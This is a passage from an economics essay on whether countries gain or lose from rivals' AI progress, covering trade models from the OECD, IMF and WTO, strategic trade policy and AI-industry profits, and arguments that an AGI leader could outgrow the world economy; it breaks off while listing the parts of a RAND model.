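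A rich country therefore has little to fear from the progress of a very poor country, but more to fear from that of a near equal. Gomory and Baumol concluded that a developed country should "compete as vigorously as it can" against others at a comparable stage. This may be the closest that trade theory comes to the AI race argument, since the United States and China are each other's nearest rivals in AI. Gomory also thought that governments could influence the outcome, because countries now create many of their advantages through investment, as Taiwan and South Korea did with computer chips.

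Two think-tank economists at the conference replied. Phillip Swagel of the American Enterprise Institute accepted the theory but said that it did not describe what had happened. China's rise had given American consumers cheaper manufactured goods, and he saw no decline in America's gains from trade. Edward Graham of the Peterson Institute did not dispute the result either, but he warned against basing policy on a new theory that a later one might replace. His objection is weaker than Swagel's because it applies to any theory, including the theory behind free trade.

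Samuelson's reading of history supports Swagel on the recent past. He believed that American innovation between about 1880 and 1920 had lowered living standards in England, but that the rise of Japan and its neighbours had not lowered them in the United States. The command GNP test, which picks up losses of the kind he described, also supports Swagel. The size of any loss also depends on how much a country trades. In the two-good example, Home exports half of what it makes, a far larger share than the United States does.

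None of the three wanted tariffs. Baumol expected economic growth to far outweigh any losses from trade, as it had for two centuries. He recommended spending on education and basic research, which he pointed out would help India and China too.

### The OECD's estimates for AI

AI can raise productivity in almost every industry, so a country's trading partners will get better at making both what it imports and what it exports. For a country that sells financial services and software, such as the United Kingdom, much of the AI progress abroad will resemble Samuelson's harmful case, while for a country that buys those services it will look more like his helpful case. Economists need a model with many countries and industries to find out which effect is larger.

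Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, built one for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They first estimated how much AI would raise productivity in each industry over ten years, by multiplying three numbers:

- the average gain when a worker uses AI for a suitable task, which they put at 30 per cent on the basis of experiments
- the share of an industry's tasks that are suitable
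- the increase in the share of firms using AI.

If half of an industry's tasks are suitable for AI and the share of firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6 per cent. Average gains range from about 1 per cent in industries like farming and fishing to more than 10 per cent in industries like finance and IT services, depending on the scenario.

The third number is the hardest to predict. Filippucci and colleagues counted only firms that use AI intensively in their main business, which in 2024 meant about 4 per cent of firms in the average OECD country, 7 per cent in Ireland and 0.2 per cent in Mexico. They assumed that AI would spread as earlier technologies did, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Ten years after a breakthrough made each technology user-friendly, electricity had reached 23 per cent of its potential users in the United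 States, computers and the internet 40 per cent, and mobile phones 60 per cent. In their central scenario, AI spreads at the pace of computers and the internet.

Filippucci and colleagues then put these gains into a model of world trade with 76 economies and 45 sectors. In the model, cheaper steel in one country makes cars cheaper in another, and workers can move between industries within their own country. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, depending on the country. Over ten years, the highest figure adds up to roughly 10 per cent. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top of the range, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. The estimates for China and India are much less certain. The study's own method implied very low use of AI there, while other surveys put it about 50 per cent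 above the American level. They mostly used the higher figure.

The model divides each country's gain into three parts. The first comes from its own use of AI. The second comes from cheaper imports as other countries use AI, and it is always positive. It makes up as much as half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe, and more than half in some Latin American countries. The third comes from competition, as countries win or lose sales to one another. It is slightly positive for countries that adopt AI quickly and clearly negative for slow ones such as Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica, though those three still gain from AI overall.

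Competition has only a small effect in this scenario because every country is improving at once. This matters for the race argument because the third part would be the largest if the main benefit of AI were taking business from other countries. For most countries, it is the smallest.

### A country that goes without AI

Filippucci and colleagues also asked, for each country in turn, what would happen if it did not adopt AI while every other country did. The median OECD country gained about 0.03 percentage points of income growth a year, or 0.3 per cent over the decade. Cheaper imports helped its consumers, but its firms lost sales at home and abroad to rivals that used AI, and the two effects almost cancelled out. In a shorter summary, they write that a country cannot "free ride" on AI elsewhere.

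Three kinds of country lost the most from competition:

- small, very open economies that export services in which AI makes a big difference, such as Ireland and Luxembourg
- larger economies that specialise in such services, such as the United Kingdom in finance and Israel in information technology
- exporters of raw materials, such as Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia, whose customers can easily switch to another supplier.

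The competitive loss for Britain and Israel was about 0.2 percentage points a year, roughly a quarter of their gain from AI in the central scenario. Ireland and Luxembourg also had large competitive losses, but cheaper imports made up for them, leaving Ireland 0.14 points a year ahead and Luxembourg 0.03.

These results give governments a strong reason to encourage the use of AI, because a country that refuses it misses nearly all the gain. They provide much less support for the claim that a rival's lead does serious harm. Even when the median country used no AI while the rest of the world did, it finished the decade very slightly richer than if AI had never arrived. The race argument usually concerns a milder situation, in which both countries use AI and one is somewhat ahead.

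The same experiment looks worse when measured by relative gains. In *AI and Trade*, Yıldırım (2026) used the model to estimate what would happen if the European Union fell behind its trading partners. Its share of world income would drop by 2.5 to 4.1 per cent, a result Yıldırım calls "striking". If Europe had 18 per cent of world income, for example, it would end up with between 17.3 and 17.6 per cent. But a country's share can fall while its income rises, and most of this fall happens because other countries grow. The drop may matter a great deal to anyone worried about European influence, but it is weaker evidence that Europeans would be poor.

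The model has some important limits. It uses trade patterns from 2019, before the recent rise in trade barriers. It assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, so it leaves out the hardship of moving from a shrinking industry to a growing one. It also assumes that firms in every country can get AI, and it leaves out the companies that make AI and their profits.

### The IMF and WTO models

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an International Monetary Fund (IMF) model that follows economies year by year and includes investment, interest rates and exchange rates. It has only a few large regions and three broad sectors, while the OECD study compares the world before and after AI with much more detail on industries. In the IMF model, the boost a region gets from AI depends on how many of its jobs AI can affect, how well prepared it is in skills, infrastructure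 and institutions, and whether it can get the necessary chips and data.

Every region gains in both of the IMF economists' scenarios. In the more optimistic one, AI raises GDP after ten years by 5.4 per cent in the United States, 4.4 per cent in the EU and Switzerland, 3.5 per cent in China and 2.7 per cent in low-income countries. In the cautious one, the gains are about a third as large. The optimistic figure for the United States is about half a percentage point a year, well below the top of the OECD's range, mainly because the IMF economists assumed smaller gains in productivity.

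In the model, a modest currency effect spreads some of the American gain to other countries. AI makes American services such as education and health care much more productive, and their prices fall. The dollar then loses some of its real value, which makes American exports a little cheaper for foreigners.

The IMF economists also tested the effect of limited access to AI by halving its productivity gain in low-income countries and in every emerging economy except China. GDP in those countries ended up about 1 percentage point lower than with full access, while growth in the rich countries and China barely changed. If AI were zero-sum for living standards, the rich countries should have gained from the others' loss. But because China kept full access, the test does not show what American controls on chip exports to China would do to either country.

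According to eTrade for all, the *World Trade Report 2025* from the World Trade Organization (WTO) projects that AI could raise the value of world trade by 34 to 37 per cent by 2040, depending on how far lagging economies catch up technologically.

| Model | Detail | Horizon | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, by Filippucci and colleagues | 76 economies, 45 sectors | 10 years | Income growth higher by 0.1 to 0.95 points a year |
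| IMF, by Cerutti and colleagues | A few large regions, three sectors | 10 years | American GDP 5.4 per cent higher, low-income countries' 2.7 per cent |
| WTO, as reported by eTrade for all | Several scenarios of catching up | To 2040 | World trade 34 to 37 per cent higher |

The WTO's figure is the least useful for judging a race, because trade can grow without raising everyone's income. In Samuelson's three-good example, trade increased but Home lost a fifth of its income.

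In both the OECD and IMF models, AI will probably widen the gap between rich and poor countries, even though both groups gain. One reason, according to Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues in *AI and the global productivity divide*, is that poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most. This is a weak form of the second Great Divergence, because poorer countries fall behind but the AI used elsewhere does not make them poorer.

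### From using AI to inventing it

The models do not show that a country should race to build AI first, though people can easily draw that conclusion from results in which the countries that use AI most pull ahead. Neither model includes any benefit from having invented AI, so neither could show that invention matters. When Yıldırım writes that Europe's future depends less on frontier innovation than on putting AI to wide use, he is partly repeating an assumption of the model.

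History is a better test. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic leadership has gone to the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, whether or not they led in inventing it. Germany dominated the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain, which Ding explains by Americans' use of new machine tools across many more industries. Japan's lead in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s did not make it the leading economy either, and Ding points out that computers spread further through the American economy. He attributes such differences largely to training, since a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a new technology to ordinary businesses.

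The internet boom fits his argument fairly well. According to Filippucci and colleagues, information technology added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, and much less in Europe. Economists blame slower adoption in Europe, including in services such as retail, even though European shops could buy the same computers as American ones. This case doesn't fully separate the effect of using the technology from the effect of inventing it, because Americans had also invented much of it, and being close to its makers may have helped them use it.

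Ding has only a few cases, and the technologies in them took decades to spread. They may be a poor guide if AI spreads in a few years, or if AI systems do the adapting that once needed thousands of engineers. His argument is also about which country becomes the leading economy, so it is compatible with the inventor earning something.

*Using* AI early does matter, at least for a while. In the OECD study's fastest scenario, the share of firms using AI intensively rises over ten years from about 6 to 63 per cent in the United States and from about 1 to 29 per cent in Chile. The gap grows from 5 points to 34 before it starts to close, and Chile reaches each level of use nearly five years after the United States. By contrast, in the Microsoft figures that the Council of Economic Advisers reported, the last of the seven countries with a leading model was only 11 months behind. If those numbers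 are roughly right, a country can lose far more time by being slow to use AI than by being slow to build it.

The study also estimated that if every country used AI as much as the United States is likely to, AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth even in the countries that benefit least, compared with 0.1 on their present course. None of them would have to build a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) if they could get access to someone else's. Ireland, for example, is not home to any of the leading AI developers, but Yıldırım estimates that it gains more from AI than the United States does, because it trades a great deal and specialises in the right services.

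Trading with a country that leads in AI may speed up adoption. Filippucci and colleagues added to their model what firms learn from more advanced foreign suppliers. When they assumed that this learning works as it has for patents, it made little difference. When they assumed an effect about six times as strong, Mexico's gains from AI tripled because of its close ties with the United States. The stronger effect was assumed, not measured, so this result shows at most that a neighbour's lead might help.

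The study recommends that governments invest in skills and data centres, keep barriers to digital trade low, and encourage open-source AI. A country could do all of this without being first in any area of AI, but it would still depend on the inventors being willing to sell the technology at a price that leaves most of the benefit with its users.

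## Whether AI profits are worth fighting over

A seller with no serious rivals has little reason to leave much of the benefit with its customers. If a handful of companies can charge far more for AI than it costs them to supply, their home countries collect rents, or above-normal profits, paid by the rest of the world. Trade economists have accepted since the 1980s that a government can sometimes win such rents for its own country at another's expense. They call this strategic trade policy, and it is the main exception they allow to the argument that nations do not compete as companies do. Spencer and Brander (2008), in *Strategic trade policy*, use "strategic" in a non-military sense, for industries with so few firms that each one's profit depends on what the others decide.

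### A market with room for one

The standard example comes from *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman 1987). Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe can each build a new 150-seat aircraft. They would sell every plane to other countries, so each country's gain is its own firm's profit minus any subsidy. The market has room for only one producer, so if both build the plane, each loses 5. A firm that builds it alone earns 100. Boeing has a head start and commits first, so Airbus stays out and America gains 100.

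Now suppose that before Boeing commits, Europe's governments promise Airbus a subsidy of 10 if it builds the plane, whatever Boeing does. The profits become:

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | Boeing −5, Airbus 5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 110 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

With a subsidy of 10, Airbus makes money by building whether or not Boeing does. Boeing knows this and would lose 5 by building too, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, including the 10 from European taxpayers, so the subsidy has moved 100 in profit from America to Europe.

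If the American government makes the same promise to Boeing, both firms build. Each earns 5 after its subsidy, but each government has paid 10, so each country loses 5. Once Europe's promise is firm, America does better to give up the market and get nothing than to match the subsidy and lose 5, so a rival's subsidy is not a good reason to subsidise in this market.

It can be good advice in a market where both firms make money, which is the case that James Brander and Barbara Spencer analysed in 1985. Suppose the price of an aircraft is 15 minus the number sold, and each one costs 3 to build. Each firm chooses how many to build, given what the other is building. A subsidy of 3 per aircraft then has these effects:

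| Who subsidises | Boeing builds | Airbus builds | Price | America's gain | Europe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Europe only | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

When only Europe pays a subsidy, Airbus expands and Boeing cuts back because less of the market is left for it to serve. If Airbus had announced without a subsidy that it would build 6 planes, Boeing would not have believed it, because Airbus would have earned more by building fewer.

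Each government now does better by subsidising, whatever the other does, yet each ends up with 10 when it could have had 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Brander and Spencer concluded that governments should negotiate agreements not to subsidise. Only the countries that buy the aircraft clearly gain from the subsidies, because they get 10 planes at a price of 5 instead of 8 at a price of 7.

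The actual aircraft market was closer to this second one. European support for Airbus first succeeded commercially in the late 1970s, according to Baldwin and Krugman, but Boeing stayed in the business.

### The conditions

A country gains from this kind of policy only if several things are true at once:

- Few firms sell the product.
- Newcomers cannot enter and compete the profits away.
- The profits stay in the country that paid for them.
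- Other governments do not retaliate.
- The government picks the right industry and the right policy.

Krugman doubted that all of these conditions would often hold at once. If a market has room for four or five firms, competition between them drives down the price, and a subsidy mostly benefits foreign customers. He quoted the economist Avinash Dixit's question for such cases: "Where's the rent?" A favoured industry also bids up the cost of engineers and capital for every other industry, so a government has to know that the gain in that industry exceeds the losses in the others. Companies that want subsidies will lobby for them whether or not they meet the conditions.

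Even the direction of the policy can be wrong. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that the right policy depends on how firms compete. If they compete by deciding how much to produce, as in the aircraft table, the government should subsidise exports. If they compete by setting prices, it should usually tax exports, because the tax discourages the country's own firm from starting a price war. Krugman concluded that free trade was still a sensible rule of thumb, though it had "irretrievably lost its innocence".

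### Profits in chips, cloud, models and applications

Companies make money from AI mainly by designing chips, renting out data centres full of them (the cloud), training models, and building applications on top of the models. The conditions hold much better in some of these businesses than in others.

**Chips.** Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Its operating income, after production and research costs, was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue, up from $36 billion a year earlier. Profits on that scale are almost certainly rents. Rivals need years to design comparable chips, and many customers have written their software for Nvidia's. Most of the profit accrues in the United States, although some shareholders are foreign and Taiwanese factories make the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* points out that the company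 also depends on China for critical minerals.

The chip business therefore meets the first three conditions fairly well. It offers less support for the idea that governments can pick winners, since Nvidia started out making graphics chips for video games. Nvidia's margins may also have peaked. According to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent next quarter. One quarter's forecast is not enough to show that competitors are catching up.

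**Cloud.** The largest cloud companies sell many things besides AI, so their profits from it are hard to isolate. Nvidia's sales give some idea of how easily others can enter the market. Of its $107.6 billion in data-centre sales, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies. The rest came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, and had grown by 195 per cent in a year, compared with 110 per cent for data-centre sales as a whole. These growth rates imply that the largest cloud companies' share fell from about 69 to 56 per cent. Newcomers with enough money can evidently enter the market. But for now, computing power is scarce enough for its owners to charge a lot for it, as the accounts of one of their biggest customers show.

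**Models.** That customer is Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's filing that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. But its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs it much more than power under long contracts. Excluding share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' charitable donations, it made a 15 per cent profit.

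OpenAI's finances were much worse. Its revenue in the same quarter was about $10 billion, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, put its operating loss at $10.9 billion, so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. The two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026).

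These companies also compete on price. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts", and price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. If they compete mainly on price, Eaton and Grossman's result applies, and a government that wanted the most profit from foreign customers would tax model exports, which no government in the race is considering.

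**Applications.** Almost any software company can pay for access to a model and build a language tutor or a customer-service assistant on it, so competition should keep rents small. The exceptions are companies that control access to customers through a phone's operating system or widely used office software. Much of the value also goes to users, and the United States ranks only 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, according to a Microsoft estimate cited by the Council on Foreign Relations.

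### How much national income is at stake

The American economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year, or $8 trillion a quarter. Against that total, the latest quarterly results look like this:

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Profit or loss as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 0.97% |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −0.01% |
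| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −0.14% |

Together the three made about $66 billion, or 0.8 per cent of GDP. Nearly all the money is in chips, and some of it comes from the model companies' heavy spending on computing power.

One per cent of GDP is a lot for a single company. It is about forty times Krugman's 1990s estimate of what America could gain from winning Japanese high-technology markets, and that estimate counted only higher wages. His figure is therefore the wrong basis for dismissing AI rents.

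Nvidia's profit is still small beside what a country might gain by using AI. It equals roughly a fifth of what AI adds to American GDP over ten years in the IMF economists' optimistic scenario, and half in their cautious one. It also overstates what America gains at other countries' expense, because many of Nvidia's biggest customers are American, and their payments move money from one group of Americans to another. The full 1 per cent is closer to what the country would lose if a foreign company took over Nvidia's whole business, at home and abroad.

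The profits could grow. Nvidia's more than doubled in a year, and two more doublings would take them to nearly 4 per cent of today's GDP. Investors also expect the model companies to become very profitable. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic hopes to list its shares at $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times. To earn 5 per cent a year on the combined $2.65 trillion, the two would eventually have to make about $130 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of American GDP. That is a useful estimate of the annual profits from models if both companies do well, and it is less than half of what Nvidia already makes.

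The race argument depends as much on which part of the AI industry earns the profits as on how large they are. Politicians who talk about winning the race usually mean building the best models first, but the proven rents are in chips, where the United States is already far ahead. OpenAI has lost money despite building leading models, and a country with the best model in the world could too.

### What free models do to prices

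Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the owners of closed models can charge. Suppose a closed model does a task worth $10 to a customer. An open-weight model does it slightly less well, producing a result worth $8, and costs $1 to run. The customer gains $7 by using the open model, so the closed model's owner can charge at most $3. If the open model improves until its result is worth $9.50, that maximum falls to $1.50, even though the closed model has not changed.

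The rent a company earns on a model therefore depends on how far the model is ahead of the best free alternative, not on how useful the model is. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a company has to keep making expensive improvements to keep its prices up. A government that pays for its companies to stay ahead may only be helping them maintain their current profits.

It is uncertain how strongly this limit works in practice. Anthropic's price cuts came to about 3.5 per cent of its quarterly revenue, and they may have been a response to OpenAI rather than to free models. Its revenue also grew twelvefold in a year when customers could have downloaded capable models for free. Many businesses will clearly pay for the best model, at least for difficult work. But the limit can work even if few customers switch, because their purchasing departments will know that they could.

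Open-weight models don't have the same effect on chips. Someone who downloads a model still needs computers to run it, so cheap models may even increase Nvidia's sales. They move rents from the companies that train models to those that supply the hardware.

### The case for taking the rents seriously

Today's losses may be a poor guide to how the industry will end up. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer is comparatively cheap, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest training cost per customer. *Artificial Intelligence and International Trade* (Goldfarb and Trefler 2018) treats scale as one of the basic sources of advantage in AI, along with competition and how knowledge is created and spreads. If a company also learns from its users, more customers give it a better product, which attracts more customers. The Council on Foreign Relations sees such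 a feedback loop already helping the United States, because most countries start with American platforms and tools. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money for the same reason that Airbus once did, and whoever survives will be able to raise prices.

Knowledge that spreads between firms can have a similar effect on whole countries. Krugman noted in 1987 that there is no conflict if companies can learn from research done in other countries, as they often can by taking products apart. But some knowledge spreads through personal contact and stays in places like Silicon Valley. He wrote that if the world has room for only one such place, countries cannot avoid competing for it unless the winner compensates the others.

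*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) gives the fullest account of what the losers might suffer. In the paper's model, a country imports all its AI from a single foreign company, which charges each firm one fee for access and another for use. Firms that adopt AI no longer need unskilled workers. Those workers crowd into the rest of the economy, and their wages fall. The foreign company can raise its fees until firms are only just better off with AI than without it. Firms still adopt it because each considers only its own costs, not the falling wages or the money leaving the country.

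The ratio of the country's welfare with AI to its welfare without it is then the product of three factors: the effects of cheaper goods, of less variety as the number of firms falls, and of the change in national income. Suppose that people spend half their income on goods made with AI, and that the cost of making these goods falls by a tenth. Cheaper goods alone raise welfare by 5.4 per cent. If access fees drive out enough firms to reduce welfare by 2.6 per cent, and lower wages reduce national income by 5 per cent, the result is 1.054 × 0.974 × 0.95 = 0.975. The country is 2.5 per cent worse off than it would be without AI, even though AI has made its firms more productive.

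In this model, displaced workers can be hurt again if the price of AI goes up, because higher fees make goods more expensive without bringing the jobs back. If a government caps only one of the fees, the company can raise the other.

This is a serious objection to the reassuring results of the OECD and IMF models, which leave out the profits of AI companies. Part of it already applies to chips. A country that buys $1 billion of Nvidia's products gives the company about $670 million in operating profit. But Athey and Scott Morton's model shows what a monopolist could do and does not measure what AI companies charge. Companies that cut their prices and lose billions are not yet behaving like the monopolist in the model. The model also fits small importing countries far better than the United States, which owns most of these companies. It would apply to Americans only if a foreign company came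 to control a part of the industry that nobody else could supply.

It also doesn't follow that an importing country should race to build its own AI. Athey and Scott Morton put most weight on competition, and suggest that open models and fast followers may keep prices down. They also suggest that governments may need to regulate both fees, and that spending on health care or education could create work for displaced people. They see a role for industrial policy, which might help a country enter the profitable parts of the industry or strengthen its bargaining position. To bargain from a stronger position, a country needs a credible alternative supplier, which doesn't have to be the best in the world or even domestic.

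### Selling the whole stack

In July 2025, on the day he promised to win the AI race, Trump signed an executive order called *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Under the order, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and federal agencies can support the sales with loans and guarantees. This is the policy behind Sacks's hope that the world will run on American technology.

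Its best justification is lock-in. A ministry that builds its services on American chips and models may keep buying them for many years, so a loan that wins the first sale could pay for itself several times over. Selling chips and models together also lets America use its strength in chips to win customers for its models, which face tougher competition.

However, the programme is a flawed way to capture rents from both chips and models. Nvidia hardly needs help to find buyers, and computing power is so scarce that Anthropic pays extra to get it quickly. Loans that attract more foreign orders for chips are likely to raise costs for American customers or make them wait. Models are not scarce in this way, but their makers compete on price, so foreign buyers will probably keep much of any subsidy. The government has also shut its companies out of much of China's very large market, though it would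 want those sales if it were mainly after profits. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter, as summarised by secwatch.observer, includes no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

### Subsidies and AI nationalism

Direct subsidies can be judged more simply, by whether they change what the rival does. In the aircraft example, a subsidy of 10 was enough to keep Boeing out. Governments trying to do the same in AI have to influence companies that spend far more than they do. Federal spending on AI research was about $3.1 billion in 2024 (Aaronson, 2025, *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*). Nvidia now makes that much in operating profit every four days, and Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure.

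China's companies are even less likely to leave the market, because their government will not let them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the Chinese government spent $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over the past decade. Aaronson reports that 17 Chinese city governments promised start-ups vouchers for computing power, and that a 2022 directive tells state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. She describes the directive as retaliation for American restrictions. Because both governments are so determined to compete, the realistic outcome is the bottom row of the second aircraft table, where both subsidise and both earn less.

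Aaronson calls such policies AI nationalism. They include subsidies closed to foreigners, rules requiring local suppliers, and limits on a rival's access to chips, data or capital. She asks whether some of them are "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, a term the economist Joan Robinson used in the 1930s for policies that benefit one nation at the expense of the rest. She thinks the clearest candidate is the American effort to deny China chips, data and capital all at once. The European Union, by contrast, offers time on its supercomputers only to European firms, and an American research programme is open only to researchers in the United States. Both programmes may distort trade, but neither was designed to hurt anyone.

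Aaronson expects AI nationalism to strengthen the few giant companies that already dominate, and poor countries to suffer most. They need AI to keep their exports competitive, but have to pay for it "as rents to the very countries" that subsidise the industry. She also warns that firms protected from foreign rivals may grow lazy, though the evidence she cites is mixed. Competition from Chinese imports seems to have made European firms more inventive and American firms less so, while a World Bank study found that American export controls reduced innovation in both countries. She acknowledges that her cases are selective, and she does not estimate how much any of these policies costs.

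Her conclusion that AI competition "is not a zero-sum game" is right about AI as a whole but too strong for rents. When one company takes a monopoly profit from another, the first company's country gains what the second's loses. Supporters of AI nationalism can point to that, and some of them will use strategic trade theory for support rather than guidance, as Krugman said mercantilists do. The theory gives them a reason to seek rents only where its conditions hold, and for now they hold only in chips.

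The benefits also depend on whether a country closes its market. Krugman recalled that European governments once bought telephone equipment mainly from their own national suppliers, so no supplier sold enough to bring its costs down. AI programmes that shut out foreign companies could have the same effect. Japan's schemes for sharing industrial data, by contrast, are open to foreign companies, according to Aaronson. Such a programme may earn its own country no rents, but it helps new suppliers compete, which lowers prices for every country that buys AI.

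## Whether an early lead could keep growing

Krugman's figures cover decades in which the large economies grew at fairly steady rates and copied one another's technology. Under those conditions, an early lead does not increase the leader's share of the total. If economies of 60 and 40 both double in 30 years, they reach 120 and 80, and the larger one still has 60 per cent. If the smaller one can also copy what the larger one invents, it may catch up, as Japan largely did.

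Some researchers think AGI could make growth speed up as an economy gets bigger, and let the leader improve its technology too quickly, or guard it too closely, for others to copy. An early lead could then keep growing until rivals could no longer catch up, giving the leader a decisive economic advantage.

### Growth that rises with size

Tom Davidson made the simplest version of this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a country can use its output to build more factories but not more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could build both. More output would pay for more computers and robots, which would produce more output. That loop alone would make the economy grow fast but at a steady rate. If some of the new workers also did research that made all the others more productive, the growth rate would keep rising.

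Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of k times its current output, so one that is twice as big grows twice as fast. When kt reaches 0.015, the economies of 60 and 40 have become:

- 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600
- 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100

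The larger economy's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent, although both economies have the same technology and the same k. A little later, at kt = 0.016, their outputs are 1,500 and 111. Soon after, the larger economy's output becomes infinite under the equation, so the equation can only describe a phase that ends when growth reaches physical limits.

Davidson calls his ideas speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. He notes that growth in recent history has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. The argument therefore depends on AGI changing how growth works, and it has no precedent in any past lead.

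### Trade, self-sufficiency, copying and precedent

The equation assumes that a country grows only from its own resources. But countries that trade freely can use each other's factories, materials and inventions, so they count as one economy in the equation. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves and left America out, then by kt = 0.012 the American economy would have grown from 25 to 36, and the rest of the world's from 75 to 750. To outgrow the rest of the world on its own, a country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

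Davidson thinks that the United States could outgrow the rest of the world by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain would take America's share from 25 per cent to about 70 per cent. (Here the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 25:75 to 200:75.) China might outgrow the world instead if superintelligence requires a huge industrial effort. A group of countries could also do it, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

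The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. For example, advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Even then, a leader with more than half of world output would keep that share and could still extend its lead. It might only need to threaten to stop trading, because other countries might accept trade terms that preserved its lead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

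Davidson suggests that a country that cuts itself off might face only a few weeks of slower growth. His equation implies that this is true only if the break comes late. An economy that shrinks to a third of its size takes three times as long as before to grow by any given factor. The extra wait is short if output is already doubling every week, but it could last decades if the country cuts itself off while growth is still ordinary.

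He finds the objection from technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to other countries, much harder to answer. Other countries can copy what the leader had to discover. OpenAI's mere announcement of o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, made similar systems much easier to build. Developers can also train their own models on a rival model's answers, and engineers can take apart any chip or robot they manage to buy.

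The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. AGI would make thinking abundant, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would still be in other countries. American AI companies would sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, whose workers would follow the AI's instructions to build new kinds of robots. If several AI companies competed for this business, the Germans might keep most of the gains. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

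To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that its companies badly wanted to make. That would reduce everyone's output, including America's, but give America a larger share of the total. Davidson doubts that the United States as it is now would do this to other democracies. He thinks it would be more likely if a small group seized power, or if America and its allies extended today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

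His last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for some of its members to break away. Suppose 100 people each control 1 per cent of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second reply is stronger. In a bloc of countries, small allies that helped the United States past half of world output would have to trust it not to drop them once it could pass that mark alone.

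Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it had more than half of world output, accepted a short-term loss and made a determined, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. Even then the lead might be temporary. The leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up unless it had already claimed a resource they couldn't copy. His main candidate is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of that energy.

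Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company is better coordinated than a country and could refuse any sale that helped its rivals. But it would need to own more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of it. Starting with $1 trillion, a company would have to double its capital every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. Davidson expects capital to double about once a year just after AGI, though he later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had first improved itself very rapidly.

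### RAND's model of a growing lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a more detailed model for the research organisation RAND. It has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gap between them in four things:

- technology, or how good their AI is
- deployment, or how much of their work AI does
- hardware, or the chips, data centres and energy that run the AI
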